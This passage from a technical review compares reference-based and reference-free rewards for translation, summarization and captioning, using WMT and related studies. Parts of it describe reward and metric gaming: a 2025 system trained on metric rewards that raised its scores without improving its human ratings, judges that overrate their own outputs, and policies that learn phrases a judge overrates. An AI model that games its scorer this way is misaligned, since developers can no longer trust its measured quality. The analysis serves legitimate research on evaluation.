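People also still translate some texts better than machines do. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers for inputs that machines translate badly, and collected 3,456 of them in 109 languages. They accepted an input only if at least eight of ten machine translations broke a rule written for it and a human translation broke none. One example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". The machine translations shown used the feminine Czech word for nurse, although the sentence makes clear that both nurses are men. Because the team selected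 inputs on which machines fail, the collection can't show how common such cases are, but it does show that a strong policy can still learn from a human reference.

### Better in accuracy, worse in fluency

A more careful study complicates the claim that machine translations have surpassed the human reference. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators re-rate the reference and seven leading systems on 497 passages from WMT's 2024 English–Russian test. The translators spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each passage, compared with 34 seconds at WMT, and found about seven times as many errors. They scored accuracy and fluency separately from 1 to 100 and gave each error a severity from 1 to 5. The last column adds up the severities, so lower is better.

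| | Accuracy | Fluency | Total severity of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 | 11.25 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 | 12.56 |
| Human reference | 80.81 | 87.08 | 12.15 |

Two systems were more accurate than the reference, but no system was as fluent. Those two systems and the reference did not differ statistically significantly in total severity. WMT's own ranking had put the reference first for this pair, 0.1 points out of 100 ahead of Dubformer.

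The result covers one language pair and one reference, which the translation agency had already revised after WMT's organisers showed it low automatic scores. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose system came fourth on total severity. Still, the result suggests that a single reference can be better than a policy's output in one respect and worse in another. Matching this reference more closely would probably have made Claude's Russian more natural but some of its meanings less exact.

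A smaller check on WMT's 2025 English–Serbian translations points the same way, though less clearly. A researcher with translation experience marked passages that departed from the English wording but sounded completely natural. These made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation and about 3.5% in Gemini's. The share was highest, at 5.7%, in the output of GemTrans, a mid-ranked system with many grammatical errors, so people are evidently not the only source of natural phrasing.

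These findings can be true even if human references are too literal, as the evidence on translationese suggested. A reference can sound stiffer than a text originally written in Russian and still sound more natural than a machine translation.

### Summaries and medical answers

In news summarization, the references in the standard datasets set an unusually low ceiling on quality. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, hired freelance writers to produce better summaries and had people compare them with a language model's. The raters judged the two about equally good, although the freelancers paraphrased much more. Better writers can therefore raise the ceiling, but here they raised it only to about the level the model had already reached without training on their work.

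Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and compared the results with reference summaries written by the people who had posted them. People preferred the output of a supervised model, trained to imitate such summaries, to the reference only 43% of the time. They preferred the output of a model a tenth of that size, trained on a reward learned from human preferences, to the reference 61% of the time. A little of this advantage is due to its summaries being longer. After controlling for length, people still preferred a larger version of the preference-trained model to the references about 65% of the time.

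Imitation fell slightly short of the reference's quality and training on preferences surpassed it, as the ceiling argument predicts. But the preference reward didn't use a reference, so although the experiment shows that a model can surpass the reference, it doesn't show whether a model can do so when its reward is scored against one.

In medicine, experts may no longer be able to write better references than models can. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), physicians wrote ideal replies to clinical conversations, some of them starting from existing models' replies. They improved on replies from September 2024 models but not on replies from April 2025 models. A language model scored the replies against rubrics, a method that may miss improvements a physician would value, and most physicians don't write long chat replies as part of their work. Still, a developer who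 paid physicians to revise a 2025 model's replies for use as references would have had little reason to expect a higher ceiling.

### Policies that went past their references

In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) treated the reference as one more candidate. For each source sentence they took three translations: the human reference, one by GPT-4 and one by the model they were training. They scored all three with two metrics that don't use a reference, then trained the model to make the highest-scoring translation more probable and the lowest-scoring one less probable. The human reference sometimes scored lowest. The resulting model, with 13 billion parameters, matched or beat GPT-4 and the winners of WMT's competitions on automatic metrics. The measurement is the weak point, because much of the evidence of success came from the same metrics used to select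 the training examples.

Human raters scored Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 2025 WMT competitor, above the human translation in 7 of 15 language pairs. According to Kocmi and colleagues, its developers trained it using GRPO, with rewards from XCOMET and a language-model judge. Automatic metrics ranked it first in nearly every pair, but human raters did not, so part of what it learned raised its metric scores without improving its human ratings. XCOMET can run with or without a reference, so the result doesn't settle whether a reward that uses a reference can train a policy to produce better translations than that reference.

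The most direct test comes from image captions. *VCap* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) uses the reference caption as a source of facts to check rather than a text to imitate. A judge model receives the image, the reference and the policy's caption. It looks for facts in the reference that the policy left out and for claims in the policy's caption that contradict the reference. It then checks each suspected problem against the image, and follows the image if it disagrees with the reference. The policy isn't penalized for including correct details that the reference doesn't mention.

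To see why this reward could favour captions that are better than the reference, suppose an image contains N facts and the reference mentions m of them, chosen at random. If the policy's caption states c facts correctly, the probability that it covers everything in the reference is

c/N × (c − 1)/(N − 1) × … , with m factors in all

For an image with ten facts, this gives the following probabilities.

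| Correct facts in the caption | Reference with one fact | Reference with three facts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The caption with the highest expected reward contains all ten facts, even if each reference contains only one. With a three-fact reference, one false claim goes undetected 70% of the time and two go undetected 47% of the time, so the policy does best by making none. A poorer reference makes the reward less sensitive, but the same caption still scores highest on average.

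On any single image, the policy could get full marks for completeness by covering only what that reference mentions. Including more can raise its expected score because it can't predict which facts the reference will mention. This argument assumes that references mention facts at random, and real captions don't. If the writers always describe the people and never the background, the policy can leave out the background without losing reward. The ceiling therefore returns for whatever the references consistently omit, as it does with translators who share a habit.

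Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in two rounds. In the first, an existing captioning model wrote the references. In the second, they started again from the original 8-billion-parameter model and used the first-round model's captions as references. Because the first-round model's scores are known, the second round tests whether a model can outscore the one that wrote its references. They also fine-tuned the original model on the first-round model's captions, choosing the best of eight for each image. The figures are averages on two captioning benchmarks.

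| | CapMAS | DecapBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.91 | 69.17 |
| First-round policy, which wrote the references | 81.52 | 73.32 |
| Original model fine-tuned on its captions | 82.00 | 72.53 |
| Second-round policy | 83.53 | 73.67 |

Fine-tuning left the model slightly above its teacher on one benchmark and slightly below it on the other. Reinforcement learning then raised it above the model that wrote its references on both, and on two video benchmarks. The margin on DecapBench is small, and the benchmark's precision score fell from 87.80 to 86.42, although the paper says the improvement holds on every measure.

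Most of the gain in the first round came from the reference. The policy's CapMAS average was 81.04 when the judge was given only the two captions, close to the full method's 81.52, but 77.65 when it was given only the image, no better than the original model's. The team didn't repeat these tests in the second round, so it is unclear whether comparing facts without the image would also have surpassed the references.

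Human annotators broadly confirmed the gains. They checked five models' captions of 500 images for missing and false facts, and the second-round policy had the best average rank, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But its captions averaged 1,511 words, while the other models' averaged between 351 and 497. The annotators counted omissions by checking each caption against facts the other models had mentioned, which favours very long captions, and the ranking had no penalty for including too much. The policy became more complete than its references, which is what the reward measured, but many readers would still prefer a shorter caption.

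## Scoring against several references

If one reference misses most valid answers, a developer can collect more references. Zouhar and Bojar (2024) point out in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* that BLEU has always accepted several references, but researchers have rarely supplied them. Whether extra references improve a reward depends on how much they differ from one another and on how the developer combines their scores.

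### How coverage grows

Suppose a checker accepts a candidate if it matches at least one reference. Each reference matches a particular valid answer with probability p = 0.2 and a particular wrong answer with probability p = 0.05, independently of the other references. With n references, the probability of at least one match is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| References | Valid answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Difference |
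|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The last column is Youden's index, J. It more than triples between one reference and seven, peaks at nine and then falls, because by then the references cover most valid answers but each new one still adds mistakes. Counting how many references an answer matches avoids this problem. With 20 references, the valid answer matches four on average and the wrong answer only one.

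The model assumes that references are independent, but real ones often aren't. Suppose translators share a style, so that each reference matches a quarter of the valid answers with probability 0.8 and never matches the rest. One reference still covers 20% of valid answers on average, but seven cover only 25%.

Translators can also share mistakes. Suppose one source sentence in ten contains a phrase that is easy to mistranslate, half of all translators make the same mistake there, and nobody makes it elsewhere. The average rate is again 0.05, but a set of seven references for one of those sentences will almost always include the mistake. Counting matches no longer helps with those sentences, because about half the references contain the wrong answer.

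### Four ways to combine references

BLEU pools its references, so a word sequence in the candidate earns credit if any reference contains it. A developer can instead score the candidate against each reference separately and take the average or the maximum. The developer can also have people rate the references and use only the best-rated one for each text.

In the minister example, the reference is "The minister resigned on Monday after the vote". Candidate A is "Following the vote, the minister stepped down on Monday", and candidate B has the minister resigning on Sunday. Suppose the developer adds a second reference, "Following the vote, the minister quit on Monday". BLEU with one- and two-word sequences gives these scores:

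| | Candidate A (correct) | Candidate B (wrong day) |
|---|---|---|
| Original reference only | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| New reference only | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Maximum | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Pooled | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The new reference raises A's maximum score from 0.50 to 0.70, but B still scores higher because it closely matches the original reference. Averaging the scores leaves B only slightly ahead, but with only two candidates GRPO would still give B the full advantage of +1. If the developer uses the best-rated reference, the result depends on which of two correct sentences the raters happen to prefer.

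Pooling can also reward an answer for combining pieces of different references. "Following the vote, the minister resigned on Monday after the vote" mentions the vote twice and is worse than either reference. It scores 0.86 when BLEU pools the two references, compared with 0.71 when it is scored against each one separately and the higher score is kept.

Adding a third reference, "The minister stepped down on Monday after the vote", puts A ahead under all three rules that use every reference. A beats B by 0.67 to 0.57 on the average, 0.82 to 0.79 on the maximum and 1.00 to 0.79 with pooling. But if a fourth reference gives the day as Sunday and matches B word for word, B wins again on the average (0.68 to 0.60) and the maximum (1.00 to 0.82), and pooling gives both candidates 1.00.

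The average fails here because it measures overlap in wording, so one exact match outweighs several partial ones. If a checker compared only the day, three of the four references would support A and one would support B, so A would average 0.75 and B 0.25. Averaging works as a vote on the facts only if the scorer compares the facts alone.

### Evidence from human translations

More references did not help BLEU rank systems in the 2020 experiment by Freitag and colleagues. Pooling the official German reference with the second ordinary translation gave a Kendall correlation with human ratings of 0.75, slightly below the 0.76 from the second translation alone. Adding paraphrases of both left the correlation at 0.75, because the paraphrases mostly matched word sequences that the ordinary translations had already matched. Using only the better-rated of the two ordinary translations for each sentence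 raised the correlation to 0.78, close to the 0.79 from a single paraphrase.

Zouhar and Bojar had more success with individual sentences. They used four human translations of English news into Czech: two from standard agencies, one from a better agency and one by translation scholars. The table shows each metric's segment-level Kendall correlation with human scores.

| Metric | Best single reference | Average of four | Maximum of four |
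|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.137 |
| chrF | 0.128 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| BLEURT | 0.199 | 0.202 | 0.197 |
| COMET, 2020 version | 0.185 | 0.189 | 0.182 |
| COMET, 2022 version | 0.195 | 0.199 | 0.192 |

The surface metrics improved clearly. Averaging barely helped the learned metrics, and taking the maximum made them slightly worse, probably because they already account for much of the rewording that extra references would cover.

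When the researchers drew references at random from a larger pool, which included edited versions of the four translations, most of the gain came from the first seven. Edited versions of one translation are far from independent, so references that differ more may still add sizable gains after the seventh.

The choice of references mattered as well as their number. Averaging over two translations, one from a standard agency and one from the better agency, gave the same mean correlation across metrics as averaging over all four (0.166). The scholars' translations were the most expensive, but they made worse references than the better agency's (0.147 against 0.154). The scholars had restructured sentences to avoid translationese, which made it harder for metrics to match their translations with literal machine translations. Freitag and colleagues found that restructured references worked better,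 but they were ranking whole systems.

The dataset is small, and some of its results look like noise. For instance, references that laypeople had edited beat those that professionals had edited, by 0.177 to 0.163.

### Why extra references help more with single sentences

The two studies used different languages and systems, but measuring at different levels could also explain much of the disagreement. With a single reference, a sentence's score depends partly on whether its wording happens to match that reference. In Zouhar and Bojar's data, one system's translation of the headline "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best" gets BLEU scores from 10 to 100 depending on which of 13 good Czech references they use. Much of this chance variation averages out over a whole test set.

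Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, measured how well BLEU predicted the amount of editing that experts needed to correct machine translations from Arabic. On single sentences, the correlation rose from 0.512 with one reference to 0.675 with four. On groups of 64 sentences, it rose only from 0.964 to 0.973.

A reward scores one output at a time, and using several references can reduce the random error in each score. Training already averages these errors over thousands of prompts, so reducing them should mainly make training faster. If the references share a style, this can even be harmful.

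In the earlier example of a literal and a freer translation, the freer one was better by 2 points, and accidents of wording added a random error with a standard deviation of 10. Averaging over four independent references halves that standard deviation to 5, so the freer translation scores higher about 66% of the time instead of 58%. But if all four references share a style that costs the freer translation 4 points, it scores higher only about 34% of the time, compared with 42% with a single reference. In that case, the added precision makes training move faster towards the worse style.

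### Billions of translations and weighted content

Dreyer and Marcu tried to list nearly every correct translation of a sentence. Their annotators built networks of interchangeable phrases, such as "prime minister", "premier" and "head of government". Combining the work of all annotators gave a median of more than 20 billion translations per sentence. Their HyTER score is the number of edits needed to turn a candidate into the nearest translation in the network, divided by that translation's length.

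Even these networks were incomplete. Independent human translations from Arabic still needed edits amounting to 19% of their length, and translations from Chinese needed 34%. About half of the edits were small, such as an optional "the", "this" in place of "that", or a different spelling. The researchers concluded that two or three annotators per sentence were enough, but this took 4 to 7.5 hours of work for each sentence. At 4 hours each, 10,000 training sentences would take 40,000 hours.

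Such networks also wouldn't suit summaries, which can differ in what they include as well as in how they word it. For summaries, Nenkova and Passonneau (2004), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, proposed the *Pyramid method*. People identify the separate pieces of content in several reference summaries, and the weight of each piece is the number of summaries that contain it. The score is

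(total weight of the pieces in the candidate) / (highest total possible with the same number of pieces)

Suppose five people summarize the article about US mortgages. All five mention the difficulty for buyers, three give the average rate, and two mention the Federal Reserve. A summary that covers the difficulty and the Federal Reserve scores (5 + 2) / (5 + 3), or 0.88. Against a single reference that mentions the difficulty and the rate, the same summary would match only one of the two points.

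The weights give a less common choice partial credit, while a mistake that only one writer makes has a weight of only 1. This works almost like a vote among the references on each fact, which averaging BLEU scores does not provide. A developer could also use this method for a checklist reward, basing each criterion's weight on how many references contain it. But the weights would still favour content that most writers include out of habit.

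### References written by language models

Human references are expensive, so researchers have had language models write variations of them. In *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite each human reference in ten ways, such as by changing its sentence structure, voice or formality. They scored each candidate against the original and the ten rewrites and kept the highest score. For Chinese-to-English translation, BLEU's segment-level correlation rose from 0.145 to 0.194 and COMET's from 0.356 to 0.368. BLEU also ranked 77.7% of system pairs correctly, up from 71.5%, in contrast to Freitag and colleagues' result. The rewrites were deliberately varied, whereas Freitag and colleagues' two ordinary translations probably shared a style.

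For Chinese-to-English and English-to-German translation, averaging scores over the rewrites did worse than using the original reference alone. Zouhar and Bojar had found little difference between the average and the maximum, but all their references were serious attempts at a good translation. Tang and colleagues' instructions also produced versions in another tense or tone, which a good candidate shouldn't have to resemble.

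Taking the maximum score across references creates a risk in training that these tests can't reveal. When the team had another version of GPT-3.5 check the rewrites, 94.6% kept the reference's meaning. If errors are independent, about 43% of sentences have at least one rewrite with a different meaning. Removing those rewrites hardly changed the correlations, since the systems under test had no reason to make the same errors. But a policy that sometimes produced one of those rewrites would receive a high reward for it.

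GPT-3.5 also wasn't given the source text. Its rewrites can vary the style of the human reference, but they usually repeat its factual mistakes. If the human reference has the wrong weekday, all eleven references will usually have it.

*RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes a new reference for each response. A language model improves the response, and a judge then scores the original against the improved version. When the task is to choose between two responses, the model revises one, picked at random, and uses the other as guidance. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the response that people preferred on three sets of instructions.

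| Reference given to the judge | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 70.9% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4's own answer | 81.5% | 67.7% | 79.9% |
| Revised response | 83.0% | 72.9% | 79.0% |

The revised response was best on two of the three. One instruction was to classify "happy" and "joyful". GPT-4's own answer called them synonyms, so the judge faulted both responses for not doing the same, although "emotions" was also a reasonable answer. When the reference was instead a revised response that kept "emotions", the judge chose the right response. In story writing, where valid answers vary most, human references lowered the judge's Kendall correlation with human judgments from 0.238 to 0.176, while revised responses raised it to 0.251. In translation, human references did slightly better than revised responses (0.415 to 0.407).

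Zhang and colleagues tested the method only for judging, and it has drawbacks as a reward. The developer can't prepare the references in advance, so a GRPO group of eight answers would need eight revisions as well as eight judgements. Each candidate would also have its own reference. An error in a shared reference cancels out if it affects all candidates equally, but separate revisions can add a different error for each candidate. If the reviser misses the wrong day in candidate B, that day will stay in B's reference and match B's answer.

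### Training with several references

When Chang and colleagues compared reference writers on 1,000 hard prompts, they also trained one model on five pooled references per prompt.

| References | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Original mixture of human and model answers | 45.3 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |
| All five | 44.2 |

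Using all five sources together did not beat the best one alone, but it beat the other four and scored about 3 points above the average of the five separate runs. Several references therefore seem useful mainly when a developer doesn't know which source is best. BLEU's brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the candidate, so the shorter references probably cancelled the harm from Gemini's very long ones. The result comes from one model, and a gap of 1.1 points could be due to chance.

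Jiang and colleagues also saw little improvement, gaining only 0.4 points when they used three references instead of one to check for keywords. Both gains are smaller than one might expect from the correlations on single sentences. This may be because a single reference's errors are mostly random and already cancel out over many prompts.

### Which charges this remedy answers

Scoring against several references partly addresses the criticism that rewards penalize valid alternatives. It helps most when the reward counts matching words and the references differ in structure as well as vocabulary. Two ordinary translations may be too similar to help, and averaging over many references that share a bias can strengthen that bias.

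The effect of mistaken references depends on how the developer combines the scores. Taking the maximum makes these mistakes more harmful, because a single mistaken reference can give a wrong candidate full reward. A majority vote helps if the mistakes are independent. With three answer keys that are each wrong on 10% of questions, at least two are wrong on only 2.8%. Keys from similar language models are likely to share mistakes, so voting would help less.

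Neither the maximum nor the average removes the ceiling on quality. Under the maximum, copying the worst reference scores as high as copying the best. The average gives higher scores to whatever the references have in common. Choosing the best-rated reference for each text raises the ceiling. In Freitag and colleagues' data, the two ordinary translations had average accuracy ratings of 85.3 and 86.7, and the better of the two for each sentence averaged 92.8. Some of that increase comes from noise in the ratings, since picking the higher of two noisy ratings raises the average even if the translations are equally good.

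Machine-written references are cheap. Chang and colleagues paid about $352 for answers from four models to 50,000 prompts. At that price, adding a few varied references to a BLEU reward is reasonable even for a small gain. Human references cost far more, and in Zouhar and Bojar's budget simulations it was better to improve some of the references before paying for a second one for every sentence. Because learned metrics gain so little from extra references, a developer using such a metric would probably do better to spend the money checking one good reference for mistakes.

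## Scoring without a reference

A developer who doubts the references can also leave them out. The reward is then r = f(s, y), where s is the input, such as the source text of a translation, and y is the candidate. Because the formula doesn't include the reference y\*, none of the three charges applies directly. A valid alternative can't lose reward for differing from the reference, a mistake in the reference can't affect the policy, and a candidate that is better than anything a translator would have written can still get the highest score.

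In the minister example, a scorer that reads the source text could find the right day there even if the reference had it wrong, and there is no particular reason for it to score "resigned" higher than "stepped down".

But the scorer now has to work out what the source means, or what the answer to the question is. The same three problems can therefore recur in the scorer, which may favour certain wording, make mistakes and fail to recognise answers beyond its ability.

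### How quality estimation works

Some quality estimation metrics, like the learned metrics that use references, are trained on human ratings. COMETKiwi, for example, was trained on the same ratings as the 2022 version of COMET, but it compares the candidate only with the source text.

Other metrics compare two candidates directly. *PEAR* (Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post, 2026) trains a metric that reads a source text and two translations and predicts which is better and by how much. Training also encourages the predicted difference to change sign but keep its size when the translations are swapped. Pairwise predictions suit GRPO, which needs only the differences between candidates, but comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 comparisons.

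A developer can also prompt a general language model to score translations. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) prompts a model with fewer than 30 billion parameters to produce a score, a list of errors, suggested corrections and a fully corrected translation in a single pass. The model's scores agreed well with human judgements of whole translation systems.

### The reference hidden in the scorer

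Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that leaving out the reference only replaces it with a hidden one:

1. A reference-free metric can score any possible output for an input.
2. A program can therefore search for the output with the highest score, which turns the metric into a text generator.
3. Scoring a candidate with the metric amounts to using one generator to evaluate another.
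4. The metric therefore favours systems that resemble its own generator, and it can give a lower score to better outputs, including human ones.

One entry in WMT's 2025 campaign fits this description exactly. Lavie and colleagues report that UvA-MT scored each translation by how probable a language model found it:

score = (1/n) × Σ log π(yₜ | s, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens in the translation and yₜ is the token at position t. The translation with the highest average log-probability under the model gets the highest score, so the model's own probabilities take the place of a reference. The same model was also entered in the translation competition, so it scored its own translations. Its system-level agreement with human raters was 0.466, lower than the 0.509 of a control metric that doesn't use the translation at all.

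The argument is weaker for scorers trained on human ratings, because a model can recognise good text that it would not have written. The reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on people's preferences used no reference, yet it led to summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones. The ceiling is therefore set by the point at which the scorer's ranking stops agreeing with real quality, and not necessarily by how well the scorer itself writes.

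Metrics that use references can also favour particular outputs regardless of the reference. BLEURT, for example, scored a German hotel review highly against unrelated references. But a reference adds information about the input that the scorer may not have. CompactQE's corrected translation looks like a reference, but the judge writes it, so it adds no new information. If the judge misinterprets the source, its correction will probably contain the same error.

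The bias towards similar systems is also less harmful in training than in a competition. *In the Blind* cites evidence that language-model judges score their own outputs above equally good ones from other models. Under GRPO, a judge that overrates everything a policy writes does no harm. But if the judge overrates a certain phrase, candidates that contain it will score higher, and the policy will learn to use it.

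### The same scorers with and without references

Comparing chrF with GPT-4.1 reveals little about the value of references, because the two scorers differ in almost every other way. Three pairs of entries from the 2025 campaign allow a better comparison. TASER prompts OpenAI's o3 model, and MetricX-25 is a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3. COMET-22 and COMETKiwi are separate models that were trained on the same ratings. These are Lavie and colleagues' figures for the 14 language pairs with references.

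| Scorer | Systems, with reference | Systems, without | Segments, with reference | Segments, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.549 | 0.499 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.727 | 0.681 | 0.539 | 0.524 |
| COMET-22 and COMETKiwi | 0.709 | 0.526 | 0.539 | 0.484 |

The reference helped in all six comparisons. For TASER, it helped much more at the segment level than at the system level, and training depends on segment-level agreement.

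The campaign also included a control metric, Sentinel-cand, whose only input is the translation, so it can't check the meaning against the source. It scored 0.494 on segments, slightly above GPT-4.1's 0.489 and COMETKiwi's 0.484. On these long and difficult passages, some reference-free scorers were no better at choosing between translations than a metric that ignores the source.

Gain and colleagues cite other evidence that judges make poor use of the source. In experiments with several language models, adding the reference to the prompt generally improved the judges' agreement with people more than adding the source did. Judges also often failed when only the source showed which translation was better. This is a serious weakness in a reference-free judge, because the source is its only evidence of the intended meaning.

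### Why simple metrics did so well in 2025

At the segment level, the top three metrics in 2025 were YiSi-1 (0.558), chrF (0.554) and BERTScore (0.553). All three use references, and none was trained on human ratings. The result surprised the organisers, who looked for explanations.

When they replaced their measure of system-level agreement with a plain count of correctly ordered pairs, the scores hardly changed, so the choice of measure wasn't the cause of the simple metrics' strength at that level.

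A better explanation, at least at the system level, is that some translation systems had been tuned to score well on automatic metrics. The organisers repeated the system-level test using only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, mostly general language models and public translation services.

| Scorer | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned on metrics |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
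| GPT-4.1, no reference | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| MetricX-25, no reference | 0.681 | 0.747 |

The learned metrics improved, and MetricX-25 did almost as well without a reference as with one. Much of the reference's value for this metric seems to have come from protecting it against systems optimized to score well on metrics. In reinforcement learning, every candidate comes from a policy being optimized to score well, so this protection should matter more in training than in ordinary evaluation. However, the test covers only whole systems, and the excluded systems may have differed in other ways.

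Lavie and colleagues also compared language pairs in which raters ranked the human reference alone at the top with pairs in which they ranked it low. The five simplest reference-based metrics had system-level agreement 0.14 to 0.16 lower on the pairs with poor references. The ten scorers whose agreement rose most on those pairs, by 0.11 to 0.20, were all reference-free.

We would expect this pattern if poor references distort metric scores, but the languages also differ. The good references were for languages such as Estonian and Icelandic, and the poor ones for Russian, Chinese and German. Language models handle the second group better, which could explain part of the judges' gain, though GPT-4.1, which also used no reference, did slightly worse on that group.

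By 2026, the best judges, such as Gemini 3.6 Flash, had overtaken the simple metrics at scoring individual segments, even without references. But COMETKiwi, which also uses no reference, came last in the same figures from *Hy-MT3*, scoring 0.426 to Gemini's 0.736. The choice of scoring model evidently matters more than whether it has a reference. The comparison may also favour the judges, because the references that WMT planned for that year were all based on machine translations.

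### When the best score goes to the wrong language

WMT needed references for 16 language pairs, ten of which had no human-written or human-corrected ones. *In the Blind* describes how a team built the references with reference-free metrics. Seven models translated 3,277 documents under up to five sets of instructions, giving 26 combinations of model and instructions. Three metrics scored the translations, and a program picked one for each document.

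The first version of this program ranked the candidates by MetricX-24 and by CometKiwi-XL and chose the one with the best average rank. A language identifier then flagged 154 of the 3,277 chosen documents as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were Indonesian texts misclassified as Malay, which leaves 145 real errors. Of the 198 documents for Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. For Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian.

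The metrics had scored fluent translations into a widely used language higher than correct translations into a less common one. When the team kept whichever of the top three candidates agreed best with the other two, 87 documents were still flagged, because several candidates could be in the same wrong language.

The team solved the problem by adding the language identifier to the score. For each document, they converted the MetricX scores into standard deviations above or below the average candidate and then subtracted

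3 × p, if the identifier detects the wrong language with confidence p

If the identifier was 90% confident that a supposed Kazakh translation was in Russian, the translation's score fell by 2.7 standard deviations. With this penalty, no flagged documents remained. Without it, the new program would have chosen 162 of them, and the average MetricX score would have been about 0.05 points better on a scale from 0 to 25. A developer who looked only at the metric would therefore have preferred the version with translations in the wrong languages.

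To test the finished references, the team scored the competing systems against them with chrF and compared the resulting ranking with that of human raters. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation written from scratch, the team could rank 30 systems against either reference. The Kendall correlation with the human raters' ranking was 0.83 for the machine-made references and 0.82 for the human ones. With 435 pairs of systems, a difference of 0.01 amounts to about two pairs, so the two kinds of reference were equally useful.

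This shows that a carefully selected machine translation can replace a human reference for ranking systems. It is weaker evidence for using one in a reward, because the test covered one metric, six language pairs and no comparisons between individual translations. On WMT's 2025 data, the three selection metrics favored the same translation as people in only 56% to 58% of cases. Across all 16 language pairs, where most references had no human involvement, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.63.

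The pseudo-references also show the bias that Deutsch and colleagues predicted. GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of them, got the highest chrF score of any competing system, but human raters ranked it eighth.

The metrics' preferences also lowered the quality of the references. Human raters scored the chosen translations by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro within two points of the strongest competitors, but scored those by specialised open translation models 14 to 17 points below the same competitors. Two of these specialised models, TranslateGemma and HY-MT, supplied over 40% of the references. The paper warns that developers may have tuned some of the models on the same families of metrics that the program later used to choose among their translations, which could explain why the metrics overrated them.

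### Training with a judge that has no reference

Shi and colleagues ran the closest comparison of the two kinds of reward for general instructions. Giving judges a reference answer raised their average agreement with people by more than 5 percentage points. It also raised the rate at which different judges agreed with one another from 76.6% to 81.4%.

Weaker judges gained the most from seeing a reference. It raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 61.2% to 69.6%, but raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only from 85.6% to 85.9%. One 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly worse with the reference. GPT-4o had written the references, so they contained little that the strongest judges couldn't have produced themselves.

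The team first fine-tuned two models on reference answers written by DeepSeek-V3. Each model then wrote five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, and a scorer picked the best and the worst. Further training made the best answer more probable and the worst less probable. In two of the versions below, the fine-tuned model judged its own answers. ArmoRM, a reward model trained on preference data, uses no reference.

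| Scorer | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, fine-tuning only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE, with reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore, with reference | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| The model itself, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| The model itself, with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
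| ArmoRM, no reference | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Giving the model a reference when it judged its own answers added an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard. The smallest gain, 2.3 points for Qwen on Arena-Hard, is within the margin of error.

But the model judging without a reference beat ROUGE and BERTScore on every benchmark, even though those metrics had the references. ArmoRM nearly tied with the reference-guided judge on Llama and was slightly behind it on Qwen. A reference therefore helps a weak judge, but a better scorer without one can help as much. ArmoRM has the hidden cost of collecting preference data to train it, while the references for all 60,000 prompts cost about $40.

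Even the versions judged without a reference had learned from the references during fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how well training works with no references at all. It also doesn't test whether references limit how good a policy can become. DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, well above every model in the table, so none of them had reached the level of its references. The judge's instructions to discourage content that goes beyond the reference could hold back a policy that had reached that level.

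The reference-guided judge had its clearest advantage on coding and mathematics, where both models improved substantially. On creative tasks, Llama still gained considerably, but Qwen gained less. The difference makes sense because a judge without a reference has to solve a mathematics problem before it can check the answer, but it can judge a story by reading it.

Other work on questions with definite answers has found similar results. *VerifyBench* (2025), which tests how well models check answers, found that they were less accurate without the reference. Having a model write criteria instead of a score doesn't give it knowledge it lacks. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written from a reference answer led to better policies than rubrics written from the question alone.

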